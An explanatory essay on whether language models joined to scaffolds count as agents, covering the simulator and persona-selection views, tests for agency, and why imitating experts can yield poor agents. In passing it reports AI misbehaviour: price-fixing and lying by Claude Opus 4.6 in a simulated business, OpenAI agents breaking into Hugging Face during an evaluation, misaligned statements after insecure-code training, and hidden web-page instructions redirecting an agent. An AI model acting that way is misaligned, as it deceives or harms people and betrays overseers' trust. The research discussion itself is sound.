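# Language models that simulate agents: whether they are agents, and how training data limits what they can do

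## How a text predictor can be made to act

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Since the early 2020s, developers have connected such models to web browsers, code editors, games and robots, so that what a model writes can change something outside the conversation. People usually call this kind of system an AI agent. Researchers disagree about whether a system that imitates the writing of goal-directed people is itself goal-directed. They also want to know how well behaviour learned from text works when a machine carries it out. Both questions depend on the step from text to action, which is fairly ordinary engineering.

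### Predicting text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a passage of existing text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a huge collection of books, web pages, forum threads and computer code. After the words "she opened the fridge and took out the", a trained model gives "milk" a fair probability, "eggs" perhaps somewhat less, and "piano" almost none.

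The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one (a step called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. Close to zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, an early test of whether language models could plan household chores, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tried temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6. In some runs they generated ten candidate plans and kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability. The final plan therefore depended on the sampling settings as well as on the model.

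A model with only this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may answer a question, or it may follow it with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it on chosen examples of good replies, on people's preferences between replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or on rewards for completed tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes training on records of tool use, which contain the commands a system issued and the results.

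Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations, but the model still produces one token after another from that distribution. The change can make a large practical difference. In *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), an instruction-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 2 model solved 40% of a set of household tasks in a text game, more than the base version did with the same style of prompt.

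### From text to command

Suppose that someone asks a household robot for milk, and that a language model controls the robot. The model has no arm; it produces characters. A second program, the scaffold, executes the model's text as actions and returns the results to it as text. One trip around the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains the goal ("bring a glass of milk"), a description of what the sensors register ("you are in the kitchen; the fridge is closed") and a list of available actions.
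2. The model continues the text. Given everything in the prompt, a likely continuation is "open fridge".
3. The scaffold stops the generation, picks out that phrase and checks it against the list.
4. If the phrase is on the list, the scaffold converts it into an instruction for the robot's control software, and the door opens.
5. The sensors register the change. The scaffold turns their readings into text ("the fridge is open; it contains milk and butter") and appends this to the prompt, after the action.

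The model now predicts from a text in which the fridge is open, so "take milk" is a likely continuation. The loop runs until the task ends, the model issues a stop command, or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

Working prompts look much like this. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses one for ALFWorld, a text game in which the player directs a robot around a house. The prompt begins by describing the model as an intelligent agent, and on each turn the scaffold fills in the latest observation and the available actions. An episode stops after 25 steps.

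A similar prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes the rule "You can't make Observation by yourself". Next-token prediction explains why a developer would want this rule. Transcripts of a robot at work alternate between actions and results, so after "open fridge" the most likely continuation is a sentence reporting an open fridge with milk in it. If the model kept generating, it would write that sentence and then describe taking the milk, even though the real fridge was still shut. Step 3 of the loop, where the scaffold cuts the generation off, keeps the described result from replacing the real one. In that prompt, a failed action returns the words "Nothing happens", which a continuation describing success would not include.

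A language model computes the probability of "open fridge" in the same way whether the phrase occurs in a novel or in an agent loop. The phrase becomes a command when a program receives it and carries it out. Huang and colleagues worked in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions, where "get glass of milk" was one of their 88 test tasks. They wrote a template for each action, which turned "open fridge" into a line of code beginning with [OPEN]. The simulator accepted 47,522 different steps, one for each permitted combination of action and object. A phrase like "microwave the chocolate milk" matched none of them, although any human reader would understand it. Even a well-formed command could fail if, for example, it told the robot to grab milk from a closed fridge.

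Their model wrote its plan without receiving any observations of the room. Later that year Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the model observations from ALFWorld as it acted. They also let it write thoughts as well as actions, which has become standard. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all strings of language, the model may produce anything in A ∪ L. A string in L is a "thought", which stays in the prompt and affects later predictions but changes nothing in the house. For example, "Milk is usually in the fridge" is a thought, and "go to fridge" is an action. The model generates both by the same process, and the scaffold separates them, commonly by a label in front of each.

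Commands to a physical robot can be much finer. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in direct control of a simulated robot with two arms. On every turn the model had to either set a target position for a gripper or give up. Conventional software, with no learned component, checked each target and planned a path for the joints. If the software rejected a target, it returned an error message and the arm did not move. Otherwise the arm moved, and the next observation included how far the gripper had ended up from the target. The researchers did most of this work in simulation, partly because some unsafe actions had damaged equipment in their hardware tests.

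### Deriving an agent from a predictor

As a working definition, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on its observations to bring about some outcome. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and results, such as the full transcript of one attempt to fetch the milk. Yao and colleagues write the situation at step t as the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything observed and done so far, and the policy as π(aₜ | cₜ).

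A language model gives the probability of the next piece of text, given the text so far. If that text records an agent's observations and actions up to the latest observation, the next piece is an action. The same conditional distribution can then be used to forecast what an agent will do or as a rule for what to do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) formalizes this point. Its predictive model of an agent represents each history by how the agent would act under every possible continuation of its observations, and treats two histories as equivalent when all those predictions agree.

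In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe how to make a predictive model act by taking whatever action it predicts a capable agent would take. In their chess example, a model trained on a grandmaster's games learns to predict the grandmaster's moves. Given a new position, it predicts a move, which is then played, and the opponent's reply becomes its next observation. This makes the predictor a chess player. Although it was not trained to win, its moves tend to win because the grandmaster's did.

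A model trained on everybody's games assigns high probability to the moves of ordinary players, so to get capable play the developer has to condition the prediction on success or skill. In the set-up of Douglas and colleagues, the first token of each sequence marks whether the trajectory ended in a reward. Fixing that token to "reward" gives the policy π(a | s) = p(a | s, R = 1), where a is the action, s is the current state, and R = 1 means that the trajectory ended in a reward.

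Prompts for language models do the same thing less exactly, by describing the character flatteringly or giving examples of the task done well. Yao and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-540B with one or two human-written trajectories and left its parameters unchanged. *Towards Autonomous Agents* reports that the model completed 70.9% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, with the most probable token chosen every time. So this method can produce working behaviour from prediction alone, at least where the environment supplies short text commands. However, Douglas and colleagues warn that a good predictor of an expert usually does not make a comparably capable agent, because of the structure of the data.

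Whether such a system counts as an agent does not depend on whether its actions succeed. The milk-fetching loop as a whole appears to fit the working definition, since its actions depend on what the sensors register and tend to get milk onto the table. It is harder to say which part is the agent. Xu applies the term to the whole assembly of model, memory, tools, checks and environment. On another view, the model is a simulator, and any agent is the character whose words it generates.

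Choosing actions in response to observations is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A fixed script that drives an arm to the same shelf every morning may deliver the milk reliably without choosing anything. Models that do choose their actions can still fail most of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran two OpenAI models through the same loop, with the same commands and checking software, for 2,100 trials each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials on average and the older GPT-5.5 in 0.88%. Both selected motions in response to observations, so if the loop makes one of them an agent, it makes the other one too. The loop lets a model act, but the difference in success must come from something else.

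A plan can also look sensible but be impossible to execute. Huang and colleagues asked people whether plans written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, would complete the chores. The judges said yes about 78% of the time, but VirtualHome could execute only about 8% of the same plans. Part of the gap came from wording. Matching each phrase to the nearest permitted command raised the executable share to 73%, although the judges then approved of only about 66% of the plans.

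### The number of examples and their detail

The number of examples of a behaviour in the training data affects whether an action learned from them will work. So does their detail, meaning how much each example records of what the action requires. The two are easy to confuse because "more data" can mean either more examples or more detailed ones.

Huang and colleagues drew their tasks from a collection of chores with 2,821 entries covering 292 distinct tasks. Each entry records a chore at three levels of detail: a name such as "Watch TV", a sentence or so of instructions, and a program listing every step a simulated robot must perform. If the name were "get glass of milk", the instructions might be to take the milk out of the fridge and pour a glass. The program would also have to include walking to the kitchen, finding the fridge and opening it, steps that a person writing for other people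 could easily leave out. Each entry gives one example at each level, so the amount of detail varies while the number of examples stays the same.

Recordings of robots are much more detailed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the data for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics competition. Human operators steered a simulated robot through 100 household activities, 200 times each, which produced 20,000 episodes, 211 million frames and about 1,950 hours of recordings. An average episode lasts about six minutes and contains over 10,000 frames, with views from a head camera and two wrist cameras and readings of the robot's posture.

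Written text, by contrast, offers many examples but little physical detail. The web surely contains far more than 200 mentions of somebody taking milk from a fridge, but hardly any record the angle of the wrist or the pressure on the carton. Another million such sentences would not add those details. Meanwhile, 200 detailed recordings from a few kitchens show how to grip the carton but offer little help in a house where the milk is in the cellar.

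The commands that a scaffold accepts determine how much detail the model must provide. In ALFWorld, "take milk" is enough because the game handles the details, and Huang and colleagues likewise assumed that a lower-level controller could carry out a step like "grab cup". In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, the model had to supply gripper positions itself.

Many robot systems divide the work for this reason. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares several such divisions on simulated household tasks, including taking food out of a refrigerator. In one, a language model plans and issues instructions, such as a subtask to complete, and a separate policy trained on recorded robot motion moves the arm. The researchers collected 50 training trajectories for each of their 90 basic tasks. The planner can draw on what people have written about kitchens, while the policy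 learns wrist angles from the recordings.

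## Is the model an agent, or only the character it simulates?

When a language model writes "take milk" and a robot's arm takes the milk, people can mean at least three different things by "the agent". They may mean the neural network that computed the probabilities, the whole system of model, scaffold and arm, or the helpful robot that the text describes. As a result, they often run together three separate claims:

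1. The model can write text that portrays an agent.
2. The model, joined to a scaffold, behaves as an agent.
3. The network has goals of its own, which stay the same whichever character it is writing.

Portraying an agent is neither sufficient nor necessary for behaving as one. When a model writes a convincing burglar into a novel, no burglary takes place, because no program carries out the character's actions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that networks with random starting parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate.

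Whether a system behaves as an agent and whether its network has goals of its own are separate questions that need separate evidence. A scaffolded model might fetch the milk under one prompt and, with the same parameters, pour it down the sink under another. The system behaves as an agent both times, but its goal comes from the prompt. A network could also have a lasting goal and never show it, for instance if no prompt gave it an opportunity.

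### Learning to model authors

A model predicts human writing better if it keeps track of who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with a miniature encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them, without labeling the articles by author type.

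The trained model wrote articles in roughly the original proportions: 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Andreas then set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, and the model produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had evidently learned to represent the author, and that representation affected what it wrote next.

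Asking what this network itself believes makes little sense, since its articles will contradict one another. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, although it can act like a particular author when in the right internal state.

He extends the idea to ordinary text with a standard philosophical model of action, in which beliefs B and desires D lead to an intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U. The probability of an utterance is then a sum over all the mental states that might have produced it:

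p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D)

The model is trained only on the text, U. But someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual opinions, and a model that can infer those opinions from the first half of a document will predict the second half better.

There is some evidence that real models do this. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit's value predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable, and setting it high or low controlled the tone of new reviews the network wrote. Marks and colleagues survey more recent work that found internal features that respond to secrecy or flattery in human characters. When researchers strengthen these features, an AI assistant's own replies become secretive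 or flattering.

These findings support the claim that models can portray agents, within limits. Andreas says only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" versions of people's mental states. In one of his samples, from a 2022 version of GPT-3, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, even though she always made it for them as a child.

### The simulator and its characters

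If a network can write as any of several authors, it seems odd to identify it with one of them. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous janus, proposes calling the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student sitting an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student's lack of knowledge, because another student obeying the same laws may get it right. Similarly, janus argues that goals and beliefs belong to the characters in the text, while the network supplies the rule by which the text continues.

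In a game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning, the trained policy and the agent are usually the same thing, but in a language model the network is distinct from the characters it simulates. One network can generate a story containing several characters with opposed aims, and a character can vanish when the scene changes. An ambitious villain may fail because villains in stories usually do, which would be strange if the network shared the villain's ambition.

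*Simulators* gives two arguments against the view that the network itself has the goal of predicting text accurately. First, an agent with that goal should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off, and the essay reports no sign of either in GPT models. Second, there is no obvious way for such a goal to arise. Base-model training scores each prediction against text that already exists. It never samples the model's output and scores its consequences, so it does not favour parameters that produce useful consequences.

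From this, janus concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. For example, a model that predicts very well can simulate a very bad chess player. The thesis assumes that training has produced only a predictor, and janus leaves open whether some other objective might form inside the network.

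Defenders of the simulator view say that the state of the simulation is the text, and that each step adds one token. A sentence about a boiling kettle changes which sentences are likely to follow, but the network need not contain anything resembling hot water. The theory describes the output and leaves the internal mechanism open. Defenders clarified this weaker claim after some readers took "simulator" to mean that the network contains a working copy of the physical world, or of a human brain, and runs it forward to see what the person would type. Some critics still found the word misleading, because a network might produce a character's words by means quite unlike the character's thinking. Similarly, an actor playing a medieval king may think about the period, the script and the camera, which the king would not think about.

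Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take a similar position using the language of theatre. They describe a chatbot as playing a part that the opening prompt sketches and the conversation fills in. Unlike a human actor, who settles on a character in advance, a language model keeps many possible characters open at once. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a user tells the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start.

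This matters for agents that have to stick to a plan. Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the model could commit itself to the object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. The "thoughts" that Yao and colleagues let a model write between actions can commit it in the same way. Once "the milk is for the guest in the garden" is in the prompt, later predictions depend on it. Part of what holds the agent to a purpose is then text outside the network, which the scaffold can keep or delete.

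Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or preferences of its own, and that users who trick a chatbot into making threats have not uncovered its true self, because it doesn't have one. But they discuss only base models, and in 2026 nearly everyone who uses a language model uses one with extensive post-training.

### What post-training may add

The argument in *Simulators* relies on the premise that the consequences of a model's outputs don't shape the network. This premise fails under reinforcement learning, where the model generates replies or actions, a grader or an environment scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network may therefore be able to acquire preferences about those consequences.

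In an online debate in 2025, some writers argued that this training makes language models behave more like agents and less like simulators of agents. They compared two chess programs. A network trained to imitate grandmasters will make a mistake where a grandmaster probably would. AlphaZero, which learned by playing for the win, tries to win from every position. They thought a heavily post-trained assistant resembles AlphaZero, and described it as an agent that uses a simulator's output. Others objected that a simulator of people already simulates agents, so the two descriptions are compatible, and one of them later decided he had mostly been arguing about terminology.

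Whether the model is an agent or only the character it simulates is partly a factual question. The behaviour that fits a character will sometimes differ from the behaviour that earns reward, and the two accounts then predict different actions.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defend a position closer to the simulator view. According to their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A person who chats with Claude is talking mainly to that character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. This approach explains why models trained to write insecure code also began to generate statements about wanting to harm people. Someone who quietly puts security holes into other people's software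 is more likely than average to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since a character who wrote it was then only following instructions.

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, that a system prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They lay out a range of views on whether all of an assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant character.

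At one extreme is the operating-system view, in which the network is a neutral machine that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", named after an alien creature from horror fiction. It wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. If that view is right, understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict what the system does.

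The router view lies between these. On this view, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention, even if no character had that aim. Marks and colleagues give a similar example involving dishonesty. A base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training then rewards the model for being well informed in general while denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial would be sincere.

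They give two reasons for expecting most of the agency to lie in the Assistant. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had, and adapting an existing character is probably easier for a network than developing a new source of goals. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. The second could weaken too, if developers train models for work that no human-like character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

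One of their experiments bears fairly directly on whether the network has preferences outside the character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless probability problem that the model tends to prefer and a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The passage stopped just before the result of the flip. The model continued it with "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails exchanged, it consistently gave the preferred outcome the higher probability. Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

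The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's predictions of the user's words. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a post-trained model only predicts what a user would write, but it does not establish that the model has hidden goals. On the operating-system view, some of the Assistant's traits now affect everything the network writes. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the preferences. A third possibility is that the model has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.

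Other observations are evidence against a strong shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programming file, much as a base model might. They consider the question open. Some of their evidence is informal, and the coin-flip result comes from one developer's tests of its own model.

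### A simulated storm and a simulated sum

Even if the agency belongs to a character, one might doubt that a simulated character's agency is real. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, so by the same reasoning a simulated agent wouldn't actually do anything. The usual reply is that simulating some things, such as calculation, produces the real thing. If a model writes a story in which an accountant multiplies 347 by 28 and gets 9,716, the answer is correct, and a reader who needed the figure could use it.

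Whether a simulated agent is a real agent depends on what "agent" means. Choosing an action in light of an observation is information processing, and simulating it seems to produce the real thing, just as simulating multiplication does. If an agent must also have something at stake, such as a body to keep alive, simulated agency looks more like simulated rain, which gets nothing wet. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a dialogue agent acts but does not act for itself, although it can play a character who does.

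A simulated agent can act on the world when a scaffold executes the text the model writes. Similarly, if an engineer connects the storm simulation to a sprinkler system, people will get wet, even though the water comes from the pipes. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play affects the world, through a user or a tool such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot". In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on a case with real effects, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

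A break-in does the same damage whether the goal behind it belonged to the network or to a character. The difference still matters for preventing another one, because a different prompt might remove a character's goal, while the network's own goal could reappear under the new prompt. The reply to the storm objection therefore supports the claim that a scaffolded model behaves as an agent, but does not bear on whether the network has goals of its own.

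### Two tests for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as the view that a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. The paper criticizes a later, more formal version of this idea for considering only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent trying to stop the water.

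"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, since it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

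0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its intended side only a quarter of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that knows about the ice and wants the cheese will set off to the left. An experimenter who changes the ice and sees the mouse change direction has evidence that the mouse was trying to reach the cheese. If it still heads right, it may only have a habit of turning right.

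Whether a system is an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose parameters are frozen.

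Neither test was designed for language models, so applying them takes some interpretation. For a base model with no scaffold, the intentional stance works well on the characters it writes. A reader can predict that a thirsty character will look for a drink. The stance works badly on the network itself, because a reader who treated the network as wanting accurate predictions would expect the manipulative behaviour that *Simulators* did not find. The network also seems to fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Its outputs affect nothing outside the computer, and if someone arranged for them to do so without changing the prompt, the probabilities would stay the same. Including the training process strengthens the case for agency only a little. A different scoring rule would have produced a different network, but the network's predictions never influence the text it learns from.

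Adding a scaffold to the base model makes the intentional stance useful for the whole system. An observer who knows that the prompt is a request for milk can predict that the robot will open the fridge, and that it will look elsewhere if the fridge is empty. The prediction holds only while the prompt stays the same.

In an example of the other test, a programmer swaps two commands so that "open fridge" closes the door and "close fridge" opens it. If nothing in the prompt reveals the swap, the model will still write "open fridge". A person who didn't know about the swap would do the same, and Kenton and colleagues require only that the system adapts when it is suitably informed. They note that people are easy to inform because one can simply tell them. One can also tell a language model by adding a line to the prompt, or let it read that the door is still shut. A capable model may then write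 "close fridge".

Whether this counts as adapting depends on what "policy" means. The policy has changed if the word means how the system behaves in this kitchen after reading the notice, but not if it means the network's fixed rule from whole contexts to actions, π(a | c), which has only received a different context. Kenton and colleagues (2022) had in mind policies that need retraining before they behave differently. Language models can respond to a description of new circumstances without retraining, so the verdict on frozen policies fits them less well. An experimenter could measure how reliably a particular model does this by swapping commands in an environment such as ALFWorld, with and without a warning.

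A post-trained assistant does better on both counts. Marks and colleagues describe a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximize profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. "It is trying to make money" is a short, useful summary of that behaviour. The assistant also has preferences that persist across prompts, such as a preference for declining harmful requests, so an observer can predict something about it before reading the prompt. If the developer used reinforcement learning, the system also passes the test of Kenton and colleagues once the training process is included, because training would have produced a different assistant if different actions had led to reward. The deployed network on its own raises the same difficulty as the scaffolded base model.

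So a scaffolded model can reasonably count as an agent, and the case is stronger after post-training. Neither test shows whether the network has goals that persist across characters. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the character while keeping the network fixed, and see whether any objective remained. The coin-flip experiment is a small step toward such a test.

### The case against treating them as normal agents

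Some philosophers require more of an agent than goal-directed behaviour. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say that an agent is something that things can be "up to", as it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table. On their account, an agent's actions must always depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its environment, and must in turn alter these. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this standard, but thought that a model combined with a memory architecture and practical tools might one day do so.

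Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that memory and tools are enough. They argue that language-model agents are not normal agents, because of four defects that come from the model at the centre:

- *Statelessness.* The model keeps no record of one exchange when it processes the next. Whatever it appears to remember, somebody has put back into the prompt.
- *Randomness.* The same prompt can produce different and even contradictory outputs.
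- *Sensitivity to wording.* A small change of phrasing can change the behaviour a great deal, and a long context can dilute the instructions that defined the agent.
- *Dependence on language.* The model receives descriptions of objects and events in place of the things themselves, so an ambiguous or hostile description can alter what it takes the situation to be.

They think these defects undermine four conditions that anything must meet to be called an agent. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in another session, and describe it without contradiction. People meet these conditions by having one body and a fairly unified mind, and companies meet them through stable legal practices. But two language-model agents may share a network and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

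They think scaffolding helps less than one might expect. A memory module only adds text to the prompt, and the model may contradict that text. Tools leave a useful log of what the system did, but the model still chooses them by generating words, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can redirect it. They suspect that anything that made such a system fully stable would also remove some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

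Of the four defects, statelessness and sensitivity to wording seem the most serious, because someone who edits the prompt can replace the agent's past or its purpose. Developers can remove most of the randomness by always choosing the likeliest token, as in the ALFWorld runs of Yao and colleagues, and people are not perfectly consistent either. Dependence on language is a matter of degree, now that models also take images and output gripper positions. Perrier and Bennett accept that the practical importance of these defects is largely an empirical question. They recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity is before and during its use, but they report no such measurements. The coin-flip result suggests that at least some preferences in a post-trained model are steadier than their account implies.

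Their argument is compatible with the claim that a scaffolded model behaves as an agent, because a system can pursue a goal competently for an afternoon and still have no settled identity the next day. But it casts doubt on reasoning about such a system as if it were an employee, whom we can expect to remember yesterday's promise and to mean the same thing by it however the manager words the reminder.

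## Why predicting an expert's actions can produce a poor agent

An agent that acts by predicting an expert's actions can perform worse than the expert in two ways, even when the model's predictions about its training data are exactly right. In auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats an action it has chosen as evidence of something the expert had seen. In predictor-policy incoherence, the model chooses its action as if a weaker agent would make the later moves.

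### Copying an expert who knows more

Douglas and colleagues illustrate auto-suggestive delusion with a stock trader who knows before each trade, perhaps from a private source, whether a share price is about to rise or fall. She buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so she always makes a profit. Rises and falls are equally common. The records of her career show her trades and profits, but not the information she traded on.

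A model trained on these records correctly learns that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time, and makes a profit either way. If the model trades in her place, it lacks her private source, so it chooses "buy" or "sell" at random with equal probability. Once it has produced "buy", that word becomes part of the text from which it predicts. The model then predicts a profit with certainty, because every purchase in its training data led to one, but it will actually lose money half the time.

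The delusion is the model's false certainty, not its losses, since nobody without the trader's information could beat chance here. That certainty can make the losses worse. A person who knew she was guessing might buy only a few shares, or sell quickly if the price began to drop. The model is unlikely to predict such precautions, because the trader never needed them and the records contain none.

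The mistake comes from confusing two situations: observing an action and intervening to produce it. Someone who sees a neighbour leave home with an umbrella can infer that rain is likely, because the neighbour has probably read the forecast. Someone who picks up an umbrella at random learns nothing about the weather. Statisticians write do(a) for an action that is set from outside, independently of its usual causes. In the trader's market,

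P(profit | buy) = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) · 1 + P(fall) · 0 = 1/2

To estimate the chance of profit, a spectator who watches the trader buy should use P(profit | buy). A model that has bought shares itself should use P(profit | do(buy)), but ordinary training on the records teaches it only P(profit | buy).

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) extended this analysis to long sequences of actions. An agent that imitates an expert should treat the environment's responses as evidence and its own past actions as interventions, so it can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

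Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model had to imitate this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine was best. In the three runs they show for each method, the model that treated its past choices as evidence settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. When it treated them as interventions, it settled on the best machine every time.

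Three runs are too few to prove much, but the probabilities in the game explain the pattern. The expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best one. So when the model picks machine 3 and counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given other machine, by six. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds should fall to a third of their value, because the best machine fails a third as often as the others. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even after losing on it. Accurate feedback from the environment therefore does not always correct a delusion.

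Language models are vulnerable to this problem because their own words and other people's enter the context as the same kind of token. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model, having no good information, guesses "Maxwell". The model then has to continue a text that contains the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper. People who write such claims have usually checked them, so the model is likely to continue as if the claim were true. Douglas and colleagues, following Ortega and colleagues, suggest that this partly explains why language models tend to make things up.

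Conditioning a model on reward can cause a similar error, because in the training data a reward was also evidence that hidden circumstances had been favourable. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, so it is not evidence about those circumstances.

### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

Predictor-policy incoherence can occur without secret information. Douglas and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins a reward. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2. A sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart later wins nothing.

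Suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random in every round. Its developer then asks for a winning player by conditioning on the reward. The calculation for the first card is:

P(diamond first and reward) = 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8

P(heart first and reward) = 1/2 · 1/2 = 2/8

P(diamond first | reward) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3

The simulated agent therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because the only rewarded games that start with a diamond continue with two more. When it opens with a heart, it wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is

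1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

This is better than the random players' 3/8, but the agent could have won every game by playing diamonds.

The model is right about the players it learned from. A random player who opens with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because the next two cards must also happen to be diamonds, while one who opens with a heart wins half the time. Most winners did open with a heart. But the simulated agent would always have played the remaining diamonds, so the random players' later mistakes are irrelevant to its choice. Douglas and colleagues expect such agents to avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row, even when the agents could carry them out.

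Adding experts to the data helps, but it may not help enough. If one player in ten were an expert who always played three diamonds and the rest played at random, about 49% of winning games would open with a diamond. A model trained on this mixture and conditioned on reward would still open with a heart slightly more often than not. Conditioning on the player being an expert would work better, if the data made that possible. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompting to perform well.

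### Why more data of the same kind does not help

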